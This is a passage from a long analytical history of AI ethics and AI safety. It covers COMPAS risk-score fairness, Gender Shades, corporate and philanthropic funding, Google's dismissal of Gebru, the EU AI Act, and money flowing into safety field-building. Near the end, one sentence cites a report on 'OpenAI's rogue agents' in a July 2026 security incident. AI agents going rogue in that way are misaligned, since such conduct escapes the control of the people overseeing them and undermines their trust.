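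*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved more broadly that no method can meet three fairness conditions at once unless it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. The conditions are that a score of, say, 70% should mean a 70% chance of reoffending in both groups, that reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders should too. The result applies to a judge's guesses as much as to software.

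The theorems show that Northpointe could not have both equalised the error rates and kept predictive parity, but they don't establish which it should have chosen. Chouldechova argued that the choice depends on how courts use the score. If a high score adds a year to a sentence, the gap in the first row of the table means that black defendants who would not have reoffended serve about two and a half months longer on average than white ones. If the score decides who gets help, a mistaken high score may benefit the person.

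ProPublica and its critics also counted arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and a score that accurately predicts arrests will pass that part on to the courts.

ProPublica also made mistakes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in building the dataset had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This hardly changes the first two rows of the table, but it distorts the third, on which Northpointe's defence rested, and the group rates that Chouldechova took from the same data. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* also claims that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one, but ProPublica's own table gives 59% for white defendants and 63% for black defendants. Its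 calculation had instead shown that a higher score raises the odds of reoffending more for white defendants, who start from lower odds.

*Machine Bias* disclosed that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, one of ProPublica's funders, had developed a competing risk score. This is a real conflict of interest, but ProPublica released its data, so readers can check its calculations without trusting its motives.

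### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) did something similar for software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Two standard collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, 79.6% in one and 86.2% in the other, so they assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They graded each person's skin on a scale that dermatologists use, then used the photographs to test products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++.

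Each product classified roughly 88% to 94% of the faces correctly, but the error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. No theorem ruled out a remedy here, because a company can reduce its errors on one group without increasing them on another.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) presents *Gender Shades* as an example of outside scrutiny leading to fairer systems. A 2019 follow-up by Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini supports this. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, and the other two companies in the first study had also improved. Amazon, which the first study had not tested, had an error rate of about 31% for the same group.

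*Saving Face* (2020) describes a later test in which the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.25 percentage points at Microsoft and 0.50 at Amazon, which by then had also been publicly audited. At Clarifai, a smaller company, the gap was 19.1 points. The improvements were mostly on the task the public audits had covered, and *Saving Face* suggests that companies may fix only what outsiders measure. It also questions whether equal accuracy is the right goal. If the police use face recognition to follow protesters, a more accurate product can be worse for the people it recognises.

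Some critics therefore wanted governments to ban uses of the technology rather than improve it. San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition in May 2019. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the general face recognition business, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police forces until a federal law was in place. During this period, the people worried about extinction were asking for very little regulation.

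When *Gender Shades* appeared, Buolamwini worked at the MIT Media Lab and Gebru at Microsoft Research. Gebru had published evidence against her own employer's product, and Microsoft later improved it.

### Who paid for AI ethics

Technology companies were involved in AI ethics from early on. The Microsoft researcher danah boyd founded Data & Society, a research institute in New York, with a donation from Microsoft. Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google ran a symposium with the White House in 2016, and the next year started the AI Now Institute at New York University. In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI, which would develop good practice and give non-profit groups seats on its board. Eric Horvitz, who had convened the AAAI's sceptical panel in 2008, helped lead it.

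Foundations and wealthy individuals also funded AI ethics. In January 2017 the Omidyar Network, the Knight Foundation, LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman and others created a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI, based at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. That was nearly as much as Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI the same year. Hoffman was also one of OpenAI's first backers. The MacArthur and Ford foundations later became important supporters of AI ethics.

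AI ethics never depended on one donor's criteria as much as AI safety did. Its difficulty was that several of its funders were also companies its researchers studied.

Rodrigo Ochigame, a graduate student at MIT, argued in December 2019 that this money had a purpose. His article in *The Intercept*, *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, distinguished three possibilities for a controversial technology:

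1. No legal regulation, with companies following voluntary principles.
2. Moderate regulation, requiring technical adjustments that don't much affect profits.
3. Restrictive regulation, which limits or bans the technology.

He argued that companies promoted "ethical AI" to get one of the first two outcomes and avoid the third. He had worked on AI ethics at the Media Lab until that August, and he drew partly on what he had seen there. When California was planning to replace cash bail with risk scores, for instance, the Partnership on AI drew up requirements for using such scores responsibly. By his account, researchers at the lab feared that this would legitimise scores they thought the state should not use. He also listed companies' connections to institutes, including Data & Society and AI Now.

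An insider's account is useful evidence of what companies wanted, and it is consistent with the large number of voluntary codes. Anna Jobin and colleagues counted 84 sets of AI principles in 2019. The account is weaker evidence that the strategy worked, because the United States might well have passed no law anyway. It also explains the codes better than the field as a whole. ProPublica's reporters did not need any company's permission, and AI Now had early corporate funding but still called in 2019 for a ban on making important decisions about people's lives with software that is supposed to read emotions.

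Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla tried to measure technology companies' influence on academic AI research in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, first released in 2020. The title refers to the clothes of technology executives, and the paper compares their companies with tobacco firms, which for decades funded scientists to cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. The Abdallas searched the public CVs of 135 computer science professors working on AI at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto for funding from any of 14 technology companies. *Wired* reported that year that they could determine whether 83 of the professors had received such funding, and that 48 of those 83 (58%) had received it at some point in their careers. When the Abdallas also counted internships and past jobs, 32 of 33 professors who worked on AI ethics had some financial tie to the companies.

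The 58% figure excludes 52 professors whose funding was unclear. If none of them had taken company money, the share would be 36%, and if all of them had, it would be 74%. The study also covered four elite universities, which are a poor guide to the rest. Its larger gap is that it counted ties without testing whether funded professors reached different conclusions from unfunded ones. Historians know what tobacco companies' money was for because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents, and the Abdallas had no comparable evidence. The study's definition of a tie may also be too broad to mean much, since Gebru had one by that definition when she criticised Microsoft.

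### Google and "Stochastic Parrots"

Gebru moved from Microsoft to Google in 2018, where she and Margaret Mitchell led a team on ethical AI. In 2020 they worked with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others to write *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which asks whether language models can be too big. Google was then among the companies building the biggest models.

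"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" makes several objections to ever larger language models. Training them uses a lot of energy, and the people most exposed to climate change are unlikely to benefit from them. The training text comes from the internet, where some people write far more than others. Surveys had found that about two thirds of American Reddit users were men, for example, and Reddit links helped select the training text for one well-known model. The resulting datasets are too large for anyone to document properly. Finally, a model strings words together by probability without reference to meaning, like a parrot that picks its phrases by chance, but readers assume that somebody means what it writes. The paper cites the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". It recommends planning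 and documenting datasets before collecting them, and directing research toward goals other than size.

In this account a machine can be dangerous without understanding anything. Bender and Gebru feared that people would credit machines with understanding they lack, whereas Bostrom feared a machine that understands people very well but pursues goals other than theirs. Models have since become far more capable, which makes the comparison with parrots harder to defend but doesn't affect the complaint about whose writing the models learn from.

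Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She set conditions for doing so and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. On 2 December 2020 Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored work on making models more efficient and less biased. He had a point about energy, although researchers normally correct a wrong figure rather than withdraw the paper. The paper cited an earlier estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for a single research project, and in 2021 researchers at Google and Berkeley put the true amount at about 3 tonnes.

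That month Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review of papers on sensitive topics and had asked some researchers to "strike a positive tone". This report supports Ochigame's argument better than the dismissal alone does, because it describes a procedure rather than a quarrel between one employee and her managers. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell too, saying that she had broken its rules on confidential documents. In March FAccT, the main conference on fairness in computing, suspended Google's sponsorship.

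Many critics concluded that they could not do this work inside the companies. Access Now, a digital rights group, had already left the Partnership on AI in October 2020, saying it had seen no sign that membership changed what companies did. In December 2021 Gebru founded DAIR, an independent institute, with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations and others. A researcher who depends on Ford also has to keep a funder happy, though that funder doesn't sell language models.

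### Europe's third meaning of risk

European officials also relied on voluntary ethics at first. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write guidelines for trustworthy AI. When the guidelines appeared in April 2019, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, said that industry had dominated the group and that the final text had dropped the "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He called the result "ethics washing".

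Two years later the Commission proposed a law, the AI Act, and took its structure from product safety. Since the 1980s the European Union has set basic safety requirements for goods such as toys and machinery. The manufacturer has to show that a product meets them, sometimes with an outside inspector, and then puts a CE mark on it. Risk in this tradition combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and officials judge it by what the product is for. The proposal of April 2021 sorted uses of AI into four tiers:

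- **Unacceptable risk:** the law would ban a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live face recognition by police in public places.
- **High risk:** systems in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and courts would need risk management, suitable data, records, human oversight and a check before sale.
- **Limited risk:** people would have to be told when they were dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.
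- **Minimal risk:** everything else, with no new duties.

Researchers in AI ethics had documented many of the harms on these lists. A score that predicts reoffending, like COMPAS, would be high risk. Software that sorts faces by sex, like the products in *Gender Shades*, would in most cases need only a notice. Neither loss of control nor extinction appears on the lists. A system's tier depended on its intended purpose, so a language model with no particular purpose had no obvious place in the scheme, and legislators later had to add separate rules for such models.

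The Commission's powers help explain this choice. The EU's treaties let it harmonise the rules for products sold across its single market, and it had used that power for decades. But the EU could have put more weight on individual rights, as its data protection law does. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected in 2021 that the proposal gave people harmed by a system no right to complain, and that companies would assess their own compliance for most high-risk uses, against standards written largely by private bodies. In Ochigame's terms, the proposal was moderate regulation with a few restrictive parts, so the voluntary codes had not prevented legal regulation, at least in Europe.

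### How far apart the two fields are

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separately AI safety and AI ethics researchers work by looking at who writes papers together. From 102,329 papers presented at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They classified each paper by its keywords and each author by their papers, then mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same group.

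If authors had paired up at random, the figure would be about 50% rather than 83.1%, so there is a real divide. But 51% of these authors had published on both subjects, or used the vocabulary of both, and the 83.1% seems to leave them out, because the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) combine to exactly 83.1% if we ignore every tie to a mixed author. The figure therefore measures how the specialists on each side collaborate, and we can learn little from it about the larger group between them.

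Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between the fields is fragile, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths across the divide. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of this fragility is a feature of the co-authorship network as a whole. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. At seven steps, the gap between the camps is no longer statistically significant. Because the data begin in 2020, they can't show whether the fields moved apart after 2016 or had never been close.

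Each side explains the split differently. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) collect the two sides' complaints about each other, while warning that the two camps are partly caricatures. People in AI ethics say that safety researchers assign probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, come from a narrow and privileged group, and draw attention away from present harms. Safety researchers answer that their critics dismiss the danger with insults such as "spicy autocorrect" instead of arguments. They also compare working only on bias to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

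Bristow and colleagues think the dispute is partly factual. Safety researchers generally expect that someone will eventually build autonomous systems that people can't control, and ethics researchers generally think this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The two groups also differ in their values. Safety researchers tend to add up benefits over everyone, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already badly off. Evidence could in principle settle the first disagreement but not the second. Roytburg and Miller mention a more practical complaint, that engineers find it hard to turn a demand for justice into a change to a model.

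People have tried to bring the two camps together since at least 2019, when Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked on long-term risks at Cambridge, argued that near-term and long-term concerns often call for the same research and institutions. Bristow and colleagues find that both camps distrust AI companies and support many of the same policies. Roytburg and Miller propose joint conference tracks and shared tests, such as one that requires a model both to resist misuse and to treat groups fairly.

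Differences in method may be harder to overcome than differences in theory. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting most of them through a conference that exists partly to bring safety and ethics together. The respondents broadly agreed that the field needs more evidence about how AI affects people. But those with technical backgrounds valued research on human subjects less than the other respondents did, and worked across disciplines less often.

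## Donors, careers and forums

AI safety developed its own methods partly because much of it grew up outside universities. In 2017, a student who wanted to work on controlling advanced AI could find few professors to supervise them, very few jobs and no degree in the subject. By 2022, such a student could take an online course, spend a summer with a mentor, publish on a forum that employers read, and get a grant to cover the rent. A handful of donors paid for most of this. The organizers called it field-building, meaning the deliberate creation of a research field through grants, training, jobs, forums and prizes.

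### How grants became careers

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest of these donors. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls that a lack of talent and of a clear strategy held back its early giving. The organisation therefore funded mainly training and young research centres, and let them choose their own approaches.

In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a side project by some Stanford students, who thought a summer programme could prepare software engineers for jobs in AI safety. The project became MATS, whose first cohort under that name had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes about 100 people at a time, accepts 4% to 7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger mentions that his wife works at MATS.

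Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, explain why donors had to do so much themselves. A funder in an established field can use degrees, journals and university posts to judge who is competent. AI safety had none of these, so donors paid for substitutes. A typical career went roughly like this:

1. A student hears about AI risk from a university group, or from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that came out of effective altruism.
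2. A course or small grant lets the student work on it full-time. The Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017, typically gave $10,000 to $150,000 to individuals and new projects, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).
3. The student posts research on LessWrong or the related Alignment Forum, where readers comment and vote but nobody carries out formal peer review.
4. A company or research group reads the posts and offers a job.
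5. A few years later the former student is training newcomers, or advising a donor on which of them to fund.

The last step lets the field grow without much help from universities, and also means the same people teach, judge and hire. Some insiders dislike the emphasis on growth. *Now What?*, a post on LessWrong, describes a "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", in which recruiting two people counts as doubling your own impact. It points out that if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would do research.

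Campos and Schiff also say that donors in this field prefer to judge a grant by comparing its results with what would have happened without it. If ten other teams are already pursuing Alice's idea, paying Alice achieves little. MATS's figure of 80% doesn't make this comparison, because a programme that rejects at least 93% of its applicants picks people who might well have found such jobs anyway. Some organisations have stopped work after applying the test to themselves. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, closed one of its main programmes because its leaders could not tell whether it had reduced the danger or helped to speed up AI.

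### An outside account of the field

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a critical study of this system, in the same special issue of *First Monday* as the TESCREAL paper. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a Tech Policy Press podcast with the issue's editors and two contributors, quotes their view that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say within computer science.

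Ahmed and colleagues open their study with an imaginary undergraduate who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, and takes a job building language models in the hope of reducing the risks. The student then realises that the community behind these choices is also shaping what companies, universities, journalists and governments think about AI. Ahmed and colleagues call it an epistemic community, meaning one with clear shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Haas's definition is stricter, because it requires that others recognise the members as experts.

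Their evidence comes from four of the community's activities: online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Online community-building covers both the forums and career advice. Forecasting puts numbers on events that nobody has observed. In 2020, for example, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated even odds of transformative AI by about 2050, which supported her employer's funding priorities. Research papers turn a moral conviction about the future into technical problems. In prize competitions, a funder chooses the question and usually the judges.

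Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce each other, and that the community's influence will last because its members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. They think anyone who wants to evaluate the community's claims about AI has to understand this culture first.

The study shows convincingly that the community has its own institutions. Its evidence that these institutions make the community unusually closed is weaker, because it deliberately leaves out other communities. Researchers throughout machine learning also post papers before peer review and compete for prizes. Showing that the community is insular would require comparing its citations or hiring with those of another young field. Forecasts also get tested eventually. Berger, who long doubted that AI risk was as important as his colleagues thought, writes that people who expected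 AGI soon have predicted recent progress much better than he did.

When a reader posted the study's introduction on one of the community's forums, the few comments were about the length of its paragraphs. But people in the field have made criticisms similar to the study's. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024, and finds them more divided than an outsider might expect. When asked about the field's mistakes, some named insularity and others named its support for leading AI companies. Transformer, which Coefficient funds, accepts that safety researchers have built a separate intellectual ecosystem, and argues that they lost some of academia's strengths along with its faults. It also reports that applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold, so many more people are trying to enter the field, even if its culture is closed.

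Ahmed goes further in a later podcast episode, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, which describes the community as one that keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency, much of it rooted in American hostility to China. Fear of a Chinese lead appears in many arguments about AI, but it can't explain the field's origins, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom were worried long before China was a serious competitor. Some of the field's funding also doesn't fit with hostility to China. According to Manifund, the Astralis Foundation pays for AI safety work in Asia, including China, and for international cooperation.

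### The Future Fund

In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the billionaire head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund. It planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other longtermist causes. By September it had listed about $160 million in grants and investments. That month it announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that greatly changed its estimates of the danger from AI. The prizes complicate the charge of insularity because the fund offered the most to people who disagreed with it, although it set the terms.

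In November customers discovered that FTX could not return their deposits. The Future Fund's staff resigned on the 10th, saying they would probably be unable to honour many grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The fund had listed commitments rather than payments, so its list doesn't show how much money grantees had received. Some grantees later returned their money. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return nearly $27 million to FTX's creditors. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

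Ahmed and colleagues credit the Future Fund's money with part of the attention that AI risk received from 2022 onwards. But public attention rose after FTX collapsed in November 2022 and the field lost a major donor, which suggests that attention did not depend on the flow of money. By May 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the one-sentence statement about extinction.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen days after FTX's bankruptcy, so there was almost no time to observe the effect of the lost money alone. Open Philanthropy also replaced some of that money. Late that year it gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which FTX had funded and which went on to organise the May 2023 statement. This suggests that attention didn't depend on Bankman-Fried's continued spending. Money may still have mattered, because earlier grants had already paid for people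 who were ready to speak when journalists began to call.

Pandemic prevention lost the same donor and had no equivalent of ChatGPT, and public interest in it faded after 2022. This is only weak evidence that AI systems did more than donations to raise interest in AI, because people were tired of COVID by then and interest in pandemic prevention would probably have faded anyway.

A contributor to *The AI people have been right a lot*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that the safety community brought its ideas into the mainstream. The contributor argues that *2001*, *Terminator* and *The Matrix* had already spread the idea of dangerous machines, and that the Pope and the United Nations might have issued the same warnings once AI improved. The films explain why the idea was familiar, but they explain less about why officials in 2023 had specialists to consult, since the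 films had been out for decades without producing any.

### Fellows in Washington and in newsrooms

Some of the new careers led into government. Congress has few staff with technical training. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows who work in Congress or federal agencies. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for a first group of technology fellows. The consultants who ran the scheme then continued it as a separate organisation, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

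Politico's October 2023 investigation of Horizon, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, found more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI.

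Deborah Raji, who had tested face recognition products with Buolamwini, feared that the network would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, privacy and misinformation. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks, and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. Both pointed to older fellowships that work the same way, such as those of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 saying the programme would consider candidates "who share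 Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The document also said that candidates need not hold any particular worldview, so it doesn't contradict Zwetsloot outright, though a programme that doesn't test for belief can still attract mostly people who share its founder's interests.

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had used a similar method on a larger scale. Politico reported in 2022 that his charity had helped pay staff in the White House science office, and that he had helped fund dozens of jobs in the Biden administration through another non-profit. Schmidt had invested in AI companies and wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the White House, told Politico that Open Philanthropy was using "the same playbook". Stretton's objection applies equally to both donors,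 whatever their aims.

The investigation is good evidence of access to policymakers. Open Philanthropy gave the think tank RAND more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. That April, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy since 2019. Open Philanthropy also supported similar work in Brussels, and its grant database lists $461,069 for an organisation that ran a fellowship in European technology policy.

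It is less clear whether any of this changed a law. Congress did not pass a licensing bill, and the senators' offices said the senators made their own decisions. RAND said funders had no influence over its conclusions. A better test of influence would compare the proposals of members who had Horizon fellows with those of similar members who did not.

Donors have paid for journalism too. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has received money from Open Philanthropy, pays reporters' salaries while they cover AI for other organisations. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile commentary, lists Bloomberg, *TIME*, the *Guardian* and NBC News among the host newsrooms, says that placements can last two years, and concludes that the money buys alarming coverage. The placements give newsrooms a fair reason to tell readers who pays a reporter, but a price per article doesn't show that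 the grant changed the article. Testing that would require comparing Tarbell's reporters with colleagues on the same beat who are on the newsroom's own payroll.

### What the totals count

Estimates of this funding vary widely, mostly because people count different things. Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending alone has at least three plausible totals. Berger's letter gives $157 million for technical safety research. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $351 million, because it also counts security and field-building. Manifund adds up the public lists of two funds, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks more generally, and gets $409 million. The public lists are also incomplete. They omit, for example, the $160 million grant that Coefficient announced in July 2026 for Resolution, a new research organisation.

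A commitment is also different from a payment. Coefficient announced $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, while Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026, almost exactly a third. Adding the two figures would count the same money twice. Campos and Schiff make a related mistake when they treat the billion dollars that Musk and others pledged to OpenAI in 2015 as a donation, since OpenAI never received most of it.

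Projections are even less reliable. In March 2026 Berger warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but by September Coefficient was on track to commit over $1 billion. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* projected $350 million in 2026 from Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to rich donors, but the November edition projects $200 million.

| Kind of figure | Amount | What it is |
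|---|---|---|
| Payment | $22.7 million | One payment that Epoch AI lists for October 2026 |
| Commitment | $351 million | AI safety, security and field-building grants that Coefficient Giving approved in 2025 |
| Expected giving | $250 million | Manifund's estimate for the OpenAI Foundation's AI safety grants in 2026 |
| Endowment | about $220 billion | The paper value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI in 2026 |
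| Projection | about $40 billion a year | Possible giving for all causes from AI fortunes, if OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public |

The table lists the OpenAI Foundation with an endowment of about $220 billion, but Manifund records no AI safety grants from it in 2025. The foundation said in June that it was finalising AI grants, but by November 2026 it had not published a list of them.

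These distinctions matter for the best-known totals. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported an estimate by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture, that a few donors had spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI. The donors included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In October 2026, Weiss-Blatt put the total at about $2.9 billion and attributed about $2.0 billion of that to Coefficient Giving.

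Coefficient's share can be roughly checked. Campos and Schiff give $330 million for the years up to 2023. Adding the commitments of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025 brings the sum to about $850 million. To reach $2.0 billion by October 2026, one has to add more than a billion dollars for that year. A total that high therefore probably includes grants that Coefficient had promised but not yet paid, and perhaps money it only expected to give, or grants for neighbouring causes such as pandemic prevention. (The aggregator Longterm Wiki gives only $336 million for 2017 to 2024, but that leaves too little for the earlier years if Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024 alone.)

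Grants from smaller donors can hardly account for the remaining $0.9 billion. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has organised about $216 million since it began, and not all of it went to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that AI received about $29 million of the $34 million the fund recommended in 2025. An endowment could fill much of the gap. In 2021 Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency that the institute valued at about $665 million, but Manifund lists only $7.08 million in grants from the institute for 2025. Counting Buterin's gift in full may therefore include money the institute has not yet spent, and the gift's value depended on when the institute sold the coins.

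The Bull Moose Project, a political group, produced a larger figure. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a critical blog post, quotes the *New York Post*'s account of it, in which a network around Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Coefficient has given away about $7 billion across all its causes since it began. Coefficient Giving (2026) announced its largest grant in August, $212 million for malaria bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Bull Moose Project itself assigns only $611 million to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion.

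Manifund's tables are a better guide to the field as a whole. They add up to about $566 million for 2025, 72% of it from Coefficient, and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026, 54% of it from Coefficient. The falling share understates how much the field depends on one donor. Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient's money, also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, alongside Tallinn's $34 million. Both men have also backed another new fund, Lightcone Commons, so a grantee with three funders may still depend on two people.

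Companies have spent far more on building AI than donors have given to AI safety. By October 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, about forty times what Open Philanthropy had given to the whole AI safety field. In 2024 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $200 billion on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI, while Open Philanthropy committed $168 million to AI safety.

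Coefficient's grants, however, seem to exceed what AI companies spend on lobbying. In 2024 OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $720,000, and Meta about $24 million on all subjects. But lobbying reports leave out what companies pay to think tanks, advertisers and election committees, while most of Coefficient's grants pay for research and training. The nearly $3 million for the first Horizon fellows is more comparable to a lobbying budget, and is about the size of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined.

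### Donors with shares in the companies

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and attends its board meetings as an observer. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates how well AI companies manage risk. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, wrote the chapter on AI philanthropy with Schiff. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a blog post, adds that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its ratings and that SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. The post accepts that three downgrades suggest the ratings are not simply friendly. It objects that an investor in a drug company would have to disclose the connection when funding an evaluator of the company's drugs, while no regulator requires such disclosure in AI safety.

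Moskovitz invested in the same round. He told Politico in 2023 that any returns would go back into his philanthropy, so he doesn't expect to get richer from Anthropic, but his philanthropy has more to give away when Anthropic's value rises. At the time, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board, though he held no shares. Holden Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

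These ties give Open Philanthropy's staff reasons to trust Anthropic. Critics suspected that the ties also explained Open Philanthropy's interest in licensing, which might keep out smaller competitors. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". His opposition is evidence against the simplest form of the suspicion, but it is little help in judging subtler effects, such as an influence on which companies a grantee chooses to criticise.

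In October 2026 Coefficient said that when it or Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, invests in an AI or biosecurity company, the shares will by default go to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient's policy grants stay independent of the companies' profits. The rule does not cover donors who bring Coefficient money they made from AI shares.

Those donors may soon matter more than Moskovitz. Anthropic's founders have pledged, though not in a legally binding way, to give away 80% of their wealth, and its staff have pledged shares that the company has promised to match. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would together have about $370 billion for philanthropy if both companies listed their shares. Giving away 10% of that each year would come to $37 billion, which Berger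 rounds to $40 billion in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Much of the money would go to medicine, poverty and other causes rather than AI safety. Berger denies that Coefficient is "the Anthropic Foundation", although Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives.

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that Redwood Research, which helped investigate a serious security incident at OpenAI in July 2026, depends on philanthropy, and that much of the next wave of philanthropy will consist of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. If those shares fall sharply, the budget for checking the companies will shrink too, possibly just when they are cutting costs and most need checking. If the shares rise sharply, the people who check the companies will depend on money that a scandal could reduce.

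Berger answers that somebody has to do this work before governments are ready to, and that "you don't necessarily want [the companies] regulating themselves". Other donors or public money could reduce the dependence. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, and hoped to raise about $100 million in 2026 from more than a dozen other donors. But public funding can also involve the companies. The British government's AI Security Institute runs a fund of over £27 million for alignment research, and its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

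## Extinction becomes an official concern, 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger successor to the first ChatGPT model, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. By November the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission had both warned in speeches of human extinction from AI. Four texts from those months differ more in what they ask for than in what they fear:

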